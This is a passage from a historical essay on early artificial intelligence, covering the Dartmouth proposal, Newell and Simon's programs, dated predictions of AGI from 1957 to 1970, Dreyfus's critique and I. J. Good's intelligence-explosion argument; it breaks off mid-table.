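Rochester asked how to make a machine that shows originality. An ordinary program contains a rule for every situation its author has foreseen, and the computer follows the rules slavishly. He borrowed a theory from the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who had suggested that the brain builds small "engines" that simulate the world and predict the results of an action. The right engine already exists for a familiar problem, but for a problem nobody has solved, the available engines are slightly wrong and the solver has to modify them in some unexpected way.

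Rochester thought that the modifications should be partly but not entirely random. If a computer executed a random number as an instruction once in every 10,000 steps, he wrote, the result would probably be chaos until the computer reached a forbidden instruction or an order to stop. The nearest practical approach he knew extended the Monte Carlo method, in which a computer runs a few thousand random experiments to get a rough answer. In the extension, the mathematician uses that answer to decide which factors to neglect, then solves the simplified problem properly.

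Rochester argued against simply trying the possibilities in order, starting with the most probable. He reasoned that scientists who all followed the same order would duplicate each other's work unless they communicated in impossible detail. He also thought a machine would need some randomness to overcome the "shortsightedness and prejudices of the programmer", but he admitted he had not proved that randomness was necessary.

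He then named two reasonable approaches. A researcher could find out how the brain manages to be original and copy that, or choose a class of real problems that require originality and try to write a program that solves them. He thought either would probably succeed eventually, but he could not tell which would be quicker, "nor how many years or generations it would take".

Rochester had worked mostly on the brain, because he already knew the state of computing and wanted to master all the relevant science before attacking such a hard problem. He noted that an error in a computer's memory is as likely to be in the most significant digit as in the least, while a person who is half asleep or slightly drunk tends to say things that almost make sense. He suggested that small errors of reasoning in the brain might introduce randomness in just the right way. He had also simulated neuron nets on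 IBM's computers to test a theory of the psychologist Donald Hebb. The first experiments forced him to revise some details of the theory, and a second set was in progress. But he found too many unknown links between neuron activity and problem solving for this approach to work yet. He planned to turn next to a program for a limited class of problems.

One of the founders wrote in 1955 that copying the brain was a serious option, though he was moving away from it in the same document. He meant brain-inspired design and did not discuss reproducing any particular brain. His phrase "years or generations" is the closest the typescript comes to giving a timescale for the larger problem, but it is open-ended. He was writing about originality, so it would be a stretch to treat the phrase as a forecast for human-level AI.

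### What the authors left out

The Dartmouth proposal does not include a plan for a single general system. It describes work on parts of the problem, mostly done separately, with no commitment to join the parts together. It gives no date for human-level ability. The only research deadlines are for Minsky's design and Rochester's neuron experiments, both due by the next summer. The proposal does not mention machines more capable than people, or discuss who would control an intelligent machine or what goals such a machine might have.

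These omissions are only moderate evidence about what the applicants hoped for, because the proposal was a request for money and the Rockefeller Foundation had doubts from the start. Grace Solomonoff reports in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956* that McCarthy first approached the foundation in February 1955. When he and Shannon met Robert Morison, the foundation's director of biological and medical research, in June, Morison was very unsure that it would pay for anything so visionary. Applicants in that position would have had good reason to leave out machine takeovers. Shannon, at least, had thought about the subject, since he had written about the chapters on machines in *Erewhon* two years earlier.

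McCarthy wrote in 2006 that he had hoped for "a breakthrough towards human-level AI" at Dartmouth. He was recalling this fifty years later, and the proposal did not use the term "human-level AI", but his account fits the breadth of its conjecture. It suggests that general intelligence was a long-term hope, at least for him, while the proposal covered a few first steps.

A definition of AI that writers often quote as part of the proposal appears in a mailing list at the end of copies of the typescript. According to this definition, the problem is to get a machine to behave "in ways that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". The list names people who "participated in or visited" the summer project, so McCarthy must have added it afterwards. The Computer History Museum catalogues the list as a separate memorandum of 1956, McCarthy's *People Interested in the Artificial Intelligence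 Problem*. Solomonoff, who quotes the definition alongside the proposal, notes that it is missing from the copy that the participant Ray Solomonoff kept.

The late date matters a little, because the definition settles a point the conjecture left open by making behaviour the test, so the machine does not have to work as a person does. The definition also uses people as the standard for what counts as intelligent but not as the upper limit, so a machine that proved theorems far better than any mathematician would qualify too.

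### A name and a modest gamble

McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence". He found many of the papers that he and Shannon had received for *Automata Studies* pedestrian, and few dealt with making machines behave intelligently. For the summer project he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast", as he put it in *The Dartmouth Conference*. He vaguely remembered seeing or hearing the term before, but nobody had found an earlier use. Newell and Simon went on calling their work "complex information processing" for some years. McCarthy thought people eventually accepted that it was important for the field's name to express its long-term goal, which is further evidence that he saw the goal as larger than any of the programs then under way.

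He wrote these recollections in 1987 without looking at documents, and he remembered asking the Rockefeller Foundation for $15,000. The proposal's total is $13,500, although its budget items add up to only $13,000. The Rockefeller Archive Center confirms that the request was $13,500 for two months and reports that Morison offered $7,500 for five weeks. In a letter of 30 November 1955, Morison explained that his colleagues found the new field hard to grasp clearly and that they hesitated to risk any very substantial amount. He proposed "a modest gamble".

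McCarthy later gave the missing money as one reason the plan failed. But in 1987 he had said he did not believe the group had spent even the $7,500, and if he was right, the missing money can't have been the main reason. He also recalled that the money came only in December, when most people already had summer plans, and thought in hindsight that the group should have aimed for 1957. By his account, the main reason was that the participants had their own research to do and were not much diverted from it.

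### Eight weeks in Hanover

In May 1956 McCarthy sent Morison a list of eleven participants. Six were to stay for the whole period, three for four weeks and two for the first two weeks. Two of the six never came. Grace Solomonoff worked out the project's dates and attendance from notes that Ray Solomonoff and the mathematician Trenchard More made at the time. She concluded that it ran for about eight weeks, from around 18 June to 17 August, and that only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff stayed throughout. Ray Solomonoff's list of attendees has twenty names, but many of them stayed for a day or less. Between three and eight people attended a typical daily session, and in the fifth week there were four.

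The proposal called for ten people for two months, or twenty person-months. The three who stayed account for six of those, and the visitors can't have made up much of the difference.

In his letter to Morison, McCarthy also described a narrower plan to concentrate on programming a computer to form concepts and generalizations. He added that the group might change this when it met. On 7 August he was still looking for a common project and asked the others about chess. Shannon was interested but doubted its relevance, Selfridge and Rochester would go along with it, and Minsky strongly opposed it and preferred his own work on geometry. Julian Bigelow, an engineer who had worked with von Neumann, would tolerate chess but was not very optimistic about how good thinking machines could be in a few years. The group never agreed on a project, and McCarthy summarized that there was "no real joint work".

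The summer was still useful in some ways. Newell and Simon presented the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. Minsky had an idea for a program that would prove theorems in plane geometry and save work by trying to prove only statements that were true in a diagram. For instance, it would not try to prove two sides of a triangle equal if they were clearly unequal in the drawing. Rochester took the idea back to IBM, where Herbert Gelernter had a working program by 1959. McCarthy liked the way Newell and Simon represented information as lists but disliked their programming language. By 1958 this had led him to Lisp, which became a standard language for AI research.

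Participants also disagreed about generality. Ray Solomonoff wanted a very general system. He proposed working lightly on many problems that people can solve, to find what the problems have in common, and thought his colleagues went too deeply into difficulties peculiar to one kind of problem. During the summer he wrote a paper on a machine that would learn from worked examples to predict how a sequence of symbols continues. It would track how useful its methods had been at prediction and use this to improve itself. Most of the others preferred limited, well-defined domains such as draughts, chess and geometry, though not always as ends in themselves. According to Solomonoff's notes, Arthur Samuel, who was writing a draughts program, cared more about learning than about the game. Minsky hoped to generalize the methods of his geometry program into ways of inventing new methods.

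In his notes at the end of the summer, Solomonoff wrote that he had met some interesting people and got an idea of "how poor most thought in this field is". But he also wrote that these people might eventually invent a thinking machine simply by working on more and more interesting special problems. He at least understood a thinking machine to be the goal, and saw the narrow programs as a possible way to reach it.

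The summer also seems to have weakened interest in brain models. Minsky had come to Dartmouth with a thesis on neural nets and a learning machine made of them. He later said that none of his theories about how nets could learn had seemed likely to lead to high-level ideas, and that Solomonoff's work on symbols completely replaced his older approach. He wrote this on a memorial page for Solomonoff, a lifelong friend, so he may have overstated Solomonoff's influence. Rochester also turned to programming, so two of the four proposers moved from neurons towards direct programming at about the time the field got its name. Rochester, at least, had not given up on brain models entirely, since he presented a paper on simulations of Hebb's theory that September.

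### A careful text and a bad estimate

*AI prediction case study 1* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2013) evaluates the proposal as a prediction. It classifies the proposal as a plan, meaning a claim that a certain course of action will achieve a certain goal, and finds no "excessive optimism or overconfidence" in the full text. The proposers knew that exhaustive search was inefficient and that informal language differs from formal language, they broke the problem into sensible parts, and they had long records of success with hard technical problems. Yet the paper concludes that the predictions were "very wrong", because all the tasks turned out to be much harder than the proposers had claimed.

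Their explanation is that the Dartmouth group relied on human intuition about which tasks are hard. Computers already did mathematics that few people could do, so nothing suggested that parsing English would be harder still. Nobody had yet noticed that many tasks that are easy for people are very hard for computers, and vice versa, which researchers now call Moravec's paradox. The group also understood concepts such as abstraction informally. Because its members could formalize part of that understanding, they inferred that the rest would follow.

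This explains convincingly why the work took so long, but the verdict of "very wrong" needs some qualification. The proposal promised a significant advance on at least one problem, so unfinished tasks do not prove it wrong. The promise also depended on a selected group working together for a summer, which didn't happen. It is also unclear whether the text needed more humility, as Armstrong and colleagues suggest. The proposal said that nobody had precisely formulated its idea about language and called its conjecture about creativity clearly incomplete, and Rochester allowed for generations of work.

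The proposal is more open to criticism for claiming that the major obstacle was programming, not the capacity of the machines. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory. At six bits a character, that is too little to hold the text of the proposal. Turing thought a machine would need 10^9 bits for the imitation game, more than 13,000 times as much. Anyone who believed that such computers were nearly big enough had to assume that most of what the brain does is unnecessary for intelligence. The proposal did admit that capacity might be insufficient for many of the brain's functions, and McCarthy still thought in 2006 that the missing ingredient was new ideas. But the neural networks of the 2020s need many millions of times more memory than the 701 had, which suggests that the proposal underrated the importance of machine capacity.

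A reader who commented on the case study argued that the proposal resembles an estimate for an industrial project more than a forecast, and that people often fit such estimates to the deadline and budget instead of basing them on the work required. McCarthy's recollections support this. He had heard of a successful summer study on some defence topic at the RAND Corporation, and thought that several people working full time for a summer might make similar progress on AI. On that account, the two months came from the format of a summer study, not from a calculation of how long it takes to teach a machine to use language.

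In a later version of the paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong and colleagues call the proposal "surprisingly good", though wildly inaccurate, because it would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time. Their remark that the tasks "haven't been successfully completed even today" dates from the early 2010s, before large language models, and is now out of date.

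## Newell and Simon's programs and the dated predictions of 1957 to 1970

The Dartmouth proposal gave no date for a machine as capable as a person, but two of the workshop's visitors, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, were less cautious. Simon was a social scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, and Newell worked for the RAND Corporation, a research institute whose main customer was the US Air Force. They had written the Logic Theorist with the RAND programmer J. C. Shaw and presented it in the summer of 1956. By the end of 1957, Simon and Newell had made four predictions with a ten-year deadline, based largely on that program.

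### Working backwards from a theorem

*Principia Mathematica*, by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell, derives a large part of mathematics from a few axioms of logic. Its early chapters prove theorems about words such as "not", "or" and "implies". The Logic Theorist's task was to prove the first 52 theorems of chapter 2.

The program started from the theorem it had to prove. It first checked whether it could get the theorem by substituting expressions for the letters in an axiom or a stored theorem. If not, it looked for another statement to prove instead. To prove B, it could find a stored theorem of the form "A implies B" and then try to prove A, a step called detachment. To prove "A implies C", it could find a stored theorem "A implies B" and then try to prove "B implies C", a step called chaining. It added each new statement to a list of subproblems and treated them the same way,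 until one matched an axiom or a stored theorem or the program ran out of time or memory.

Theorem 2.45 is a good example. It states that "not (P or Q)" implies "not P": if it is neither raining nor snowing, then it is not raining. A proof by detachment goes like this:

1. No stored theorem matches the whole statement.
2. One stored theorem is "(A implies B) implies (not B implies not A)". Its second half matches theorem 2.45 if A is P and B is "P or Q".
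3. It is therefore enough to prove the first half, "P implies (P or Q)".
4. That is already a stored theorem, so the proof is complete.

The Logic Theorist took 12 minutes to prove theorem 2.45, because many stored theorems match some part of a problem and most of them don't lead to a proof. Newell, Shaw and Simon called their rules for choosing what to try "heuristics". A heuristic usually shortens the search but doesn't guarantee a solution.

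The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the 52 theorems. For theorem 2.85 it found a better proof than the one in the book, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children* recounts that the three men wrote a short article listing the program as a co-author, but the Journal of Symbolic Logic would not publish it. Man Without Qualities' *Principia Mathematica* (2010) reproduces a reply to Simon in which Russell wished that he and Whitehead had known a machine could do the work before they "wasted ten years doing it by hand".

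The result was less impressive as mathematics than as a novelty. In the summer of 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote a program for an IBM 704 that proved all of the more than 200 theorems in the first five chapters. It took about 37 minutes, with less than three spent on the proofs and the rest on reading and printing. *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (Wang, 1960) describes the method, which removes one logical word at a time until only letters are left. The program proved theorem 2.45 in about three seconds by reaching a line with P on both sides of the arrow, which makes the line valid. The two programs ran on different computers, so the method does not explain the whole difference in speed. But Wang's procedure was also certain to prove or disprove any statement of this kind, whereas the Logic Theorist had failed on 14 fairly easy ones, mostly for lack of time or memory.

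Newell, Shaw and Simon had argued for heuristics by pointing out that one automatic procedure would take thousands of years to prove theorem 2.45. Wang replied that they had picked a particularly inefficient procedure for the comparison. He thought a good theorem prover did not have to search the way a mathematician does. He saw machines as persistent plodders that can handle far more detail than people can, and thought they might find surprising new results by taking turns that people are not used to taking.

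### The General Problem Solver

From 1957, Newell, Shaw and Simon worked on a second program, the General Problem Solver (GPS). Its main method was means-ends analysis. The program compared the present situation with the goal, picked the most important difference and looked for an action that would reduce it. If something prevented that action, removing the obstacle became a new goal, and the program applied the same method to it.

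The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that GPS could solve, shows how this works. Three discs of different sizes are stacked on peg A, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move them all to peg C, one at a time, using peg B as a spare and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Suppose the program treats the position of the largest disc as the most important difference.

| Difference | Action that would remove it | Obstacle | What the program does |
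| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large disc is on A | Move it to C | Medium and small discs are on top of it | Makes it a goal to move the medium disc to B |
| Medium disc is on A | Move it to B | Small disc is on top of it | Moves small to C, then medium to B |
| Large disc is still on A | Move it to C | Small disc is on C | Moves small to B, then large to C |
| Medium disc is on B | Move it to C | Small disc is on top of it | Moves small to A, then medium to C |
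| Small disc is on A | Move it to C | None | Moves small to C |

That makes seven moves, the fewest possible. The method also produces behaviour that looks like foresight, since the program twice moves the small disc away from its goal to free a larger one.

GPS was "general" in that its problem-solving part contained nothing about discs or logic. The user described the task separately, by listing the possible situations, the permitted actions, the differences in order of importance, and which actions reduced which differences. By the end of the 1960s, Newell and his student George Ernst had used GPS on eleven kinds of task, including symbolic integration, simple sentence parsing and the missionaries and cannibals puzzle.

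This is a much weaker kind of generality than AGI requires, because the user had already done a good part of the thinking. If the user of the Hanoi program had ranked the small disc first, the program would have moved it straight to C and tried to keep it there, and the large disc could never have reached C. GPS could not work out a good ranking for a new puzzle from its rules alone, and it did not get better at one task by practising another. How a user should describe a task became a research problem too, which Ernst and Newell (1967) studied in *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver*. All eleven tasks were small and had exact rules. Newell and Simon then moved on to other kinds of program.

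### Programs as theories of thinking

An engineer would have had little reason to prefer the Logic Theorist to Wang's program, but Newell and Simon also wanted to explain how people think. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) required a theory to predict a person's performance on a given task, explain which processes the person uses and what mechanisms carry them out, and predict the incidental things that happen as the person works. A program can do all of this if it goes through the same steps as the person.

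Newell and Simon tested GPS as a theory of human problem solving by asking students to think aloud while solving logic problems, then comparing the transcripts with the program's record of its own steps. If a student considered a rule and then dropped it, the program should do the same at about the same point. By this standard, a program that went straight to the answer would be a worse theory, even though it solved the problem better. A close match would support a claim about the order of the steps, but it would not show how neurons carry them out, because very different mechanisms can follow the same steps.

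Simon meant the word "theory" literally. In a letter that Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote, he said that programs that simulate thought are theories just as much as physicists' systems of equations are. Gigerenzer and Goldstein add that almost nobody else would have made so strong a claim.

In a 1963 article quoted in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser 2016), Claude Shannon, one of the four Dartmouth proposers, sorted the work of the period into three approaches. His example of the logical approach, which looks for a procedure that solves every problem of a certain class, was Wang's program. He expected the heuristic approach, which Newell and Simon took, to make remarkable advances in the next ten or twenty years. He expected few spectacular results from the neurological approach in that time, because a simulated net had at most a few thousand neurons and nobody knew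 how to connect ten billion of them. Much later, Dreyfus and Dreyfus described the early field in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* as divided between two opposed visions of what computers could be. Newell and Simon were on the side of making a mind.

### Four predictions at a banquet

On 14 November 1957, Simon gave an after-dinner address in Pittsburgh to the Operations Research Society of America, whose members used mathematics to solve management and logistics problems. Simon and Newell (1958) published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving*, with a note that Simon delivered the address but the content was joint work.

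Simon told his audience that they had been solving the easy part of management. Their methods worked on problems that could be stated in numbers and solved by a known, practical method, but most of an executive's important decisions were not like that. A manager drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, is looking for words, and nobody can state exactly what makes a policy good. Simon thought that heuristic programs would reach such problems too. He warned that successful examples were still very few, but he mentioned a program that had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one that designed small electric motors, one that played draughts fairly well, and a computer in Illinois that composed music. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of the address, including the predictions for the next ten years.

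| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| A digital computer will be world champion at chess, "unless the rules bar it from competition" | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A digital computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | Partly true in 1976, and fully true only much later |
| A digital computer will write music that critics accept "as possessing considerable aesthetic value" | True at some point, but nobody can give an exact date |
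| Most theories in psychology will "take the form of computer programs", or else of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs" | Never came true as worded |

None of the four predictions was clearly true by 1967. The chess prediction is the easiest to judge, and it came true 30 years late. Deep Blue never held the world title, but the prediction made an exception for rules that barred computers from competing.

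The usual candidate for the theorem is the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Varsity's *In mathematics, what counts as a proof?* dates Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof to 1976. But people had conjectured the theorem in the nineteenth century, and Appel and Haken worked out the strategy and used the computer to check a very large number of cases. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory found its own proof of the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. That is closer to what Simon described, though fewer mathematicians would call the result important. AI systems of the 2020s have discovered and proved important theorems, which meets the prediction on any reading.

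Simon seems to have thought that the prediction about music had nearly come true already, since a competent judge had told him that the Illinois computer's pieces were aesthetically interesting. The year it came true depends on which critics count, but David Cope's programs, which imitated Bach and other composers in the 1980s and 1990s, are a reasonable choice. In psychology, researchers adopted much of the vocabulary of information processing, but most of their theories were never programs or statements about programs. That prediction annoyed psychologists at the time, and the address also drew criticism from mathematicians, including Richard Bellman, who had introduced dynamic programming, an optimization method.

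The four predictions are about particular achievements. Simon also made a more general claim, with no deadline. He told the audience that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that "in a visible future" the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Muehlhauser, who looked up the original sources of many early forecasts, finds it unclear what Simon meant, but thinks it sounds as if he expected highly general AI within a few decades. That seems right, because a machine that could handle every kind of problem people have worked on would have general intelligence on most definitions. Simon's claim does not require the machine to do better than people.

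A few programs for logic and board games made Simon so confident partly because many researchers of the time believed that a few principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that they could find these in chess as easily as anywhere else. Edward Feigenbaum, a student of Simon's, later described this belief in a book with Pamela McCorduck, which Muehlhauser quotes. On that view, a chess champion would be strong evidence that a general machine was close. Deep Blue is a counterexample, because it became the best chess player in the world largely through fast search, and its builders did not have to discover anything that also worked for unrelated tasks.

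### "Any work that a man can do"

In 1960, Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". This is his most quoted forecast, though writers often date it to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book. Taken by itself, it looks like a prediction of human-level AI by 1980.

Muehlhauser points out that the sentence comes from a passage about which jobs people would still have in 1980. Simon's answer relied on comparative advantage, the economic principle that each worker should do what they are relatively best at, even if someone else is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can check 100 invoices or clear two plots of rough ground, while a person can check ten invoices or clear one plot. The machine is better at both jobs, but in the time it takes to clear a plot it could check 50 invoices, while the person could check only ten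 in the time they take to clear one. So if machines are scarce, the person should clear the ground.

Simon expected offices to still have plenty of staff in 1980. He thought people would keep their greatest advantage in work in rough environments, such as operating earth-moving equipment, in some nonroutine problem solving, and in face-to-face services. He expected them to do somewhat less of an organization's daily work and somewhat more of the maintenance of the system that did it.

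This weakens the usual reading considerably but doesn't entirely refute it. As the example shows, comparative advantage is consistent with machines that can do everything, and Simon separated what machines would be capable of "technologically" from what it would be economical to use them for. He was therefore not predicting the end of human work, but he did write that machines would be technically able to do any of it by 1980, which was wrong.

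### Minsky in print and in *Life*

Marvin Minsky, another of the Dartmouth proposers, wrote in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. He presented this only as a possibility, and a lifetime is a loose deadline. He was 33 at the time and died in 2016. Still, he explicitly raised the prospect of machines more capable than people, which the Dartmouth proposal he had signed six years earlier did not mention.

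In 1967 Minsky was more definite. He was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, this should have happened by the 1990s, but it did not.

The most extreme forecast attributed to Minsky appeared in *Life* magazine on 20 November 1970, in an article by the journalist Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being", able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. The machine would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months after that.

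Minsky denied having said this as soon as he saw it in print, and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997 he again called the quotation made up. Minsky had a motive to deny the forecast, since it embarrassed him, and Muehlhauser could not find a copy of the rebuttal. But Muehlhauser collected other reasons to distrust the article. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said Darrach had described things he never saw, because the team was changing computers during his visit and had demonstrated nothing to him. Raphael also said many of the direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach misspelled the robot's name throughout, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that a suitably equipped Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, although the actual robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

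Nobody can now establish what Minsky told Darrach, so the quotation is poor evidence of what he believed. The passages from 1961 and 1967 are better evidence because they are in his own published work. Darrach also reported that other researchers thought the timetable a little wishful and commonly asked for 15 years, but this too depends on the accuracy of his reporting.

Minsky later said he had agreed with John McCarthy, who joked that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. The earliest version of the joke that Muehlhauser found dates from 1977, after the optimism had faded. McCarthy guessed "five to 500 years" and said the field needed 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project, with the Einsteins first. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, McCarthy had founded the Stanford AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in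 a decade.

### What other researchers expected

Simon and Minsky are easy to quote because they put their expectations in writing. Muehlhauser found that the great majority of early AI publications contain no forecast of when machines would reach the human level, and he suspects that sceptics had less reason to write about the timing.

Shannon is the best example of a founder who expected AI to take longer. In 1961 he said that if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate it exactly, but somebody would first have to describe the brain in full detail, which nobody could do. He thought that recognizing patterns or translating languages might need a different type of computer, in which no single component has an easily described function. Two years later he considered what people should do if machines became smarter than them and started to take over.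 He wrote that, judging by the machines of the day, this problem was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose at all.

Shannon made the first of these remarks at a panel discussion where McCarthy and Minsky tried to win over John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories. Minsky said that an IBM 704, a computer millions of times slower than a 2015 smartphone, might still be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had a larger memory, though he doubted it. He also offered to bet that the machine could eventually read handwriting faster than a human. "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Pierce asked, and wondered whether he would live to see it.

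J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who later funded much of American AI research, took a middle position. In 1960 he cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much thinking of military importance on their own before 1980. He thought people and computers would have perhaps 15 good years of working in partnership before then, but added that it might be 10 or 500.

The first survey dates from 1972. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in machine intelligence or close to it. They estimated when there would be computing systems with intelligence at the adult human level:

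| Expected wait from 1972 | Share of answers |
| --- | --- |
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

(The shares add up to 101 because of rounding.)

The median answer therefore fell between 1992 and 2022, and the largest group expected human-level machines after 2022. Only about a quarter were as optimistic as Minsky had been in 1967. The survey did not measure how confident people were, and some of the early enthusiasm may already have faded by then, so it is not a good guide to opinion in 1960. Still, nearly three in five expected human-level machines within fifty years, so most of these researchers saw general intelligence as a real but distant prospect.

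### Dreyfus's objection

Hubert Dreyfus taught philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the early 1960s. His students told him that the computer had made his theories of knowledge and perception obsolete, and that Minsky's laboratory was well on the way to a thinking machine (Brey 2001). Dreyfus investigated these claims for RAND, Newell's institution, and in his report he compared AI researchers to alchemists.

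In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) challenged programmers' conviction that a program could simulate any cognitive performance. According to Dreyfus, they inferred this from some early successes with simple forms of intelligent behaviour and a belief that intelligent activities differ only in complexity. If that belief is false, solving any number of logic puzzles is little evidence that a program could handle ordinary conversation. Dreyfus compared this sort of progress to climbing a tree to get closer to the moon.

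He thought people process information in three ways that the programs did not. A chess master is dimly aware of the whole board and notices that one corner looks weak before calculating any moves, whereas a program has to count out possibilities one by one. People can also tell what is essential in a problem from what is incidental, while GPS relied on its user to do this by ranking the differences. Finally, people can cope with ambiguity. A listener understands "I'll meet you at the bank" from the situation, usually without noticing the second meaning.

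Dreyfus then divided intelligent activity into four types. He accepted that computers could do the two that do not require these human abilities: tasks that depend on fixed associations, such as looking up words in a dictionary, and simple formal tasks, such as noughts and crosses. The other two were complex formal tasks, such as chess, and informal tasks, such as understanding everyday language. Dreyfus wrote that significant progress on these would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, whose only existing prototype was the human brain.

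Most of the field ignored Dreyfus. The longest reply came from Minsky's colleague Seymour Papert, in an MIT memo titled *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* and subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies" (Papert, 1968). Papert's main complaint, a fair one, was that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine how an algorithm might do something as a reason to believe that none could. Papert thought Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play draughts but not chess was simply muddled, and he mocked the claim that a computer could not move a mechanical arm fast enough for ping-pong. He also defended Simon against charges he considered defamatory, but mentioned that people had told him not to bother because others in the field really had made false claims about their achievements.

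Papert was right about the specific examples. In 1967 Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, beat Dreyfus. His opponents were delighted, but he protested that he had only described how badly the programs of 1965 played. Deep Blue later disproved the stronger claim that good chess needed a new kind of computer. At Bell Laboratories in the 1980s, Russell Andersson built a robot arm, controlled by digital computers, that played table tennis.

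Dreyfus did better on the main question. Muehlhauser expected to find the report weak, but after reading it he judged its criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He also found that the replies often misrepresented it. Armstrong and colleagues, who assessed the report as a prediction in *AI prediction case study 2*, call it famously combative but have also credited Dreyfus with being right on many points. GPS illustrates his criticisms, since it never got beyond small tasks with exact rules.

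His claim about hardware has held up less well, because computers now translate and hold conversations, which belong to his fourth type, and they are still digital. Muehlhauser partly defends him by arguing that when Dreyfus wrote that something was impossible for a digital computer, he often meant one programmed by the methods of his day, with explicit rules for manipulating symbols. On that reading, he was right that nobody would write down the rules of ordinary conversation. Language models learned to converse from examples instead. Their success is evidence against his claim that progress required another kind of machine, but it does not show that the kind of programming he criticized could have worked.

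## Good's argument for an ultraintelligent machine

Most forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s stopped at human-level intelligence, but I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, expected machines to go further. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued that a machine cleverer than any person would design better machines, and that these would far surpass human intelligence. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, traces the idea of artificial superintelligence to this paper and to Turing's 1951 warning.

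The argument takes up a single paragraph. Most of the paper is about memory, meaning and nerve cells, because Good thought the designers of such a machine would need to understand more about the brain, thought, or both. He had already sketched the argument in his 1959 lecture, which used the word "explosion". He also cited a book review he had written in 1951.

### One paragraph, step by step

Good's reasoning runs as follows:

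1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

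Few people would dispute step 2, but the definition in step 1 is stricter than the argument requires. A machine that excelled only at designing machines could start the same process. A machine that was mediocre at engineering would not start it or count as ultraintelligent, even if it wrote better novels and proofs than anybody.

Good's definition also compares the machine with individuals, but no one designs a computer alone. A machine could far surpass each of a thousand engineers and still get less done than all of them together. Its owners could run many copies, but then the argument depends on what each copy costs.

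Step 3 doesn't specify what the new machines are better than. A machine that beats people at design can design better machines than people can, but it doesn't immediately follow that it can design a machine better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers filled this gap in a 2010 reconstruction of the argument. If people designed the first machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design, so a better designer should be able to improve on it. This reasoning assumes that people designed the machine, rather than finding it by luck or a long blind search, and that a better machine is possible.

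Chalmers's version has three stages: human-level AI, AI that exceeds the best human minds, and AI that exceeds them by a very wide margin. He expected each stage to follow soon after the one before unless something prevented it, such as a disaster or a decision not to build the machines. Good made no such exception when he wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) considered whether machine intelligence might have an upper limit. Machines might never do more than retrieve information, translate languages and write uninspired poetry at great speed. In that case, he thought, the main hope for an explosion in science would be specially bred men and women. He considered it "odds on" that there was no such limit, and added that if there was, the bred geniuses might find a way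 past it. In a footnote he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons would become impossible to organise, like an oversized company, which would explain why people are not much cleverer than they are. He preferred other explanations, such as the size of head a person can carry without becoming top-heavy.

An editor of the 1962 volume added a note saying that some scientific problems might delay even a very good artificial intelligence for a long time. His example, psychical research, now looks like a poor choice, but the objection is sound because even a brilliant designer has to wait for the results of experiments.

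### How much better, and how soon

The main gap in the argument is at step 4. Even if every machine can design a better one, this settles neither how much better the next one will be nor how long it will take. Suppose that the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and that its immediate successor scores 110. What happens next depends on the rule for later gains:

| Rule | 1st successor | 5th successor | 10th successor | In the long run |
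| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each gain is half the one before | 110 | 119.4 | 119.98 | Never reaches 120 |
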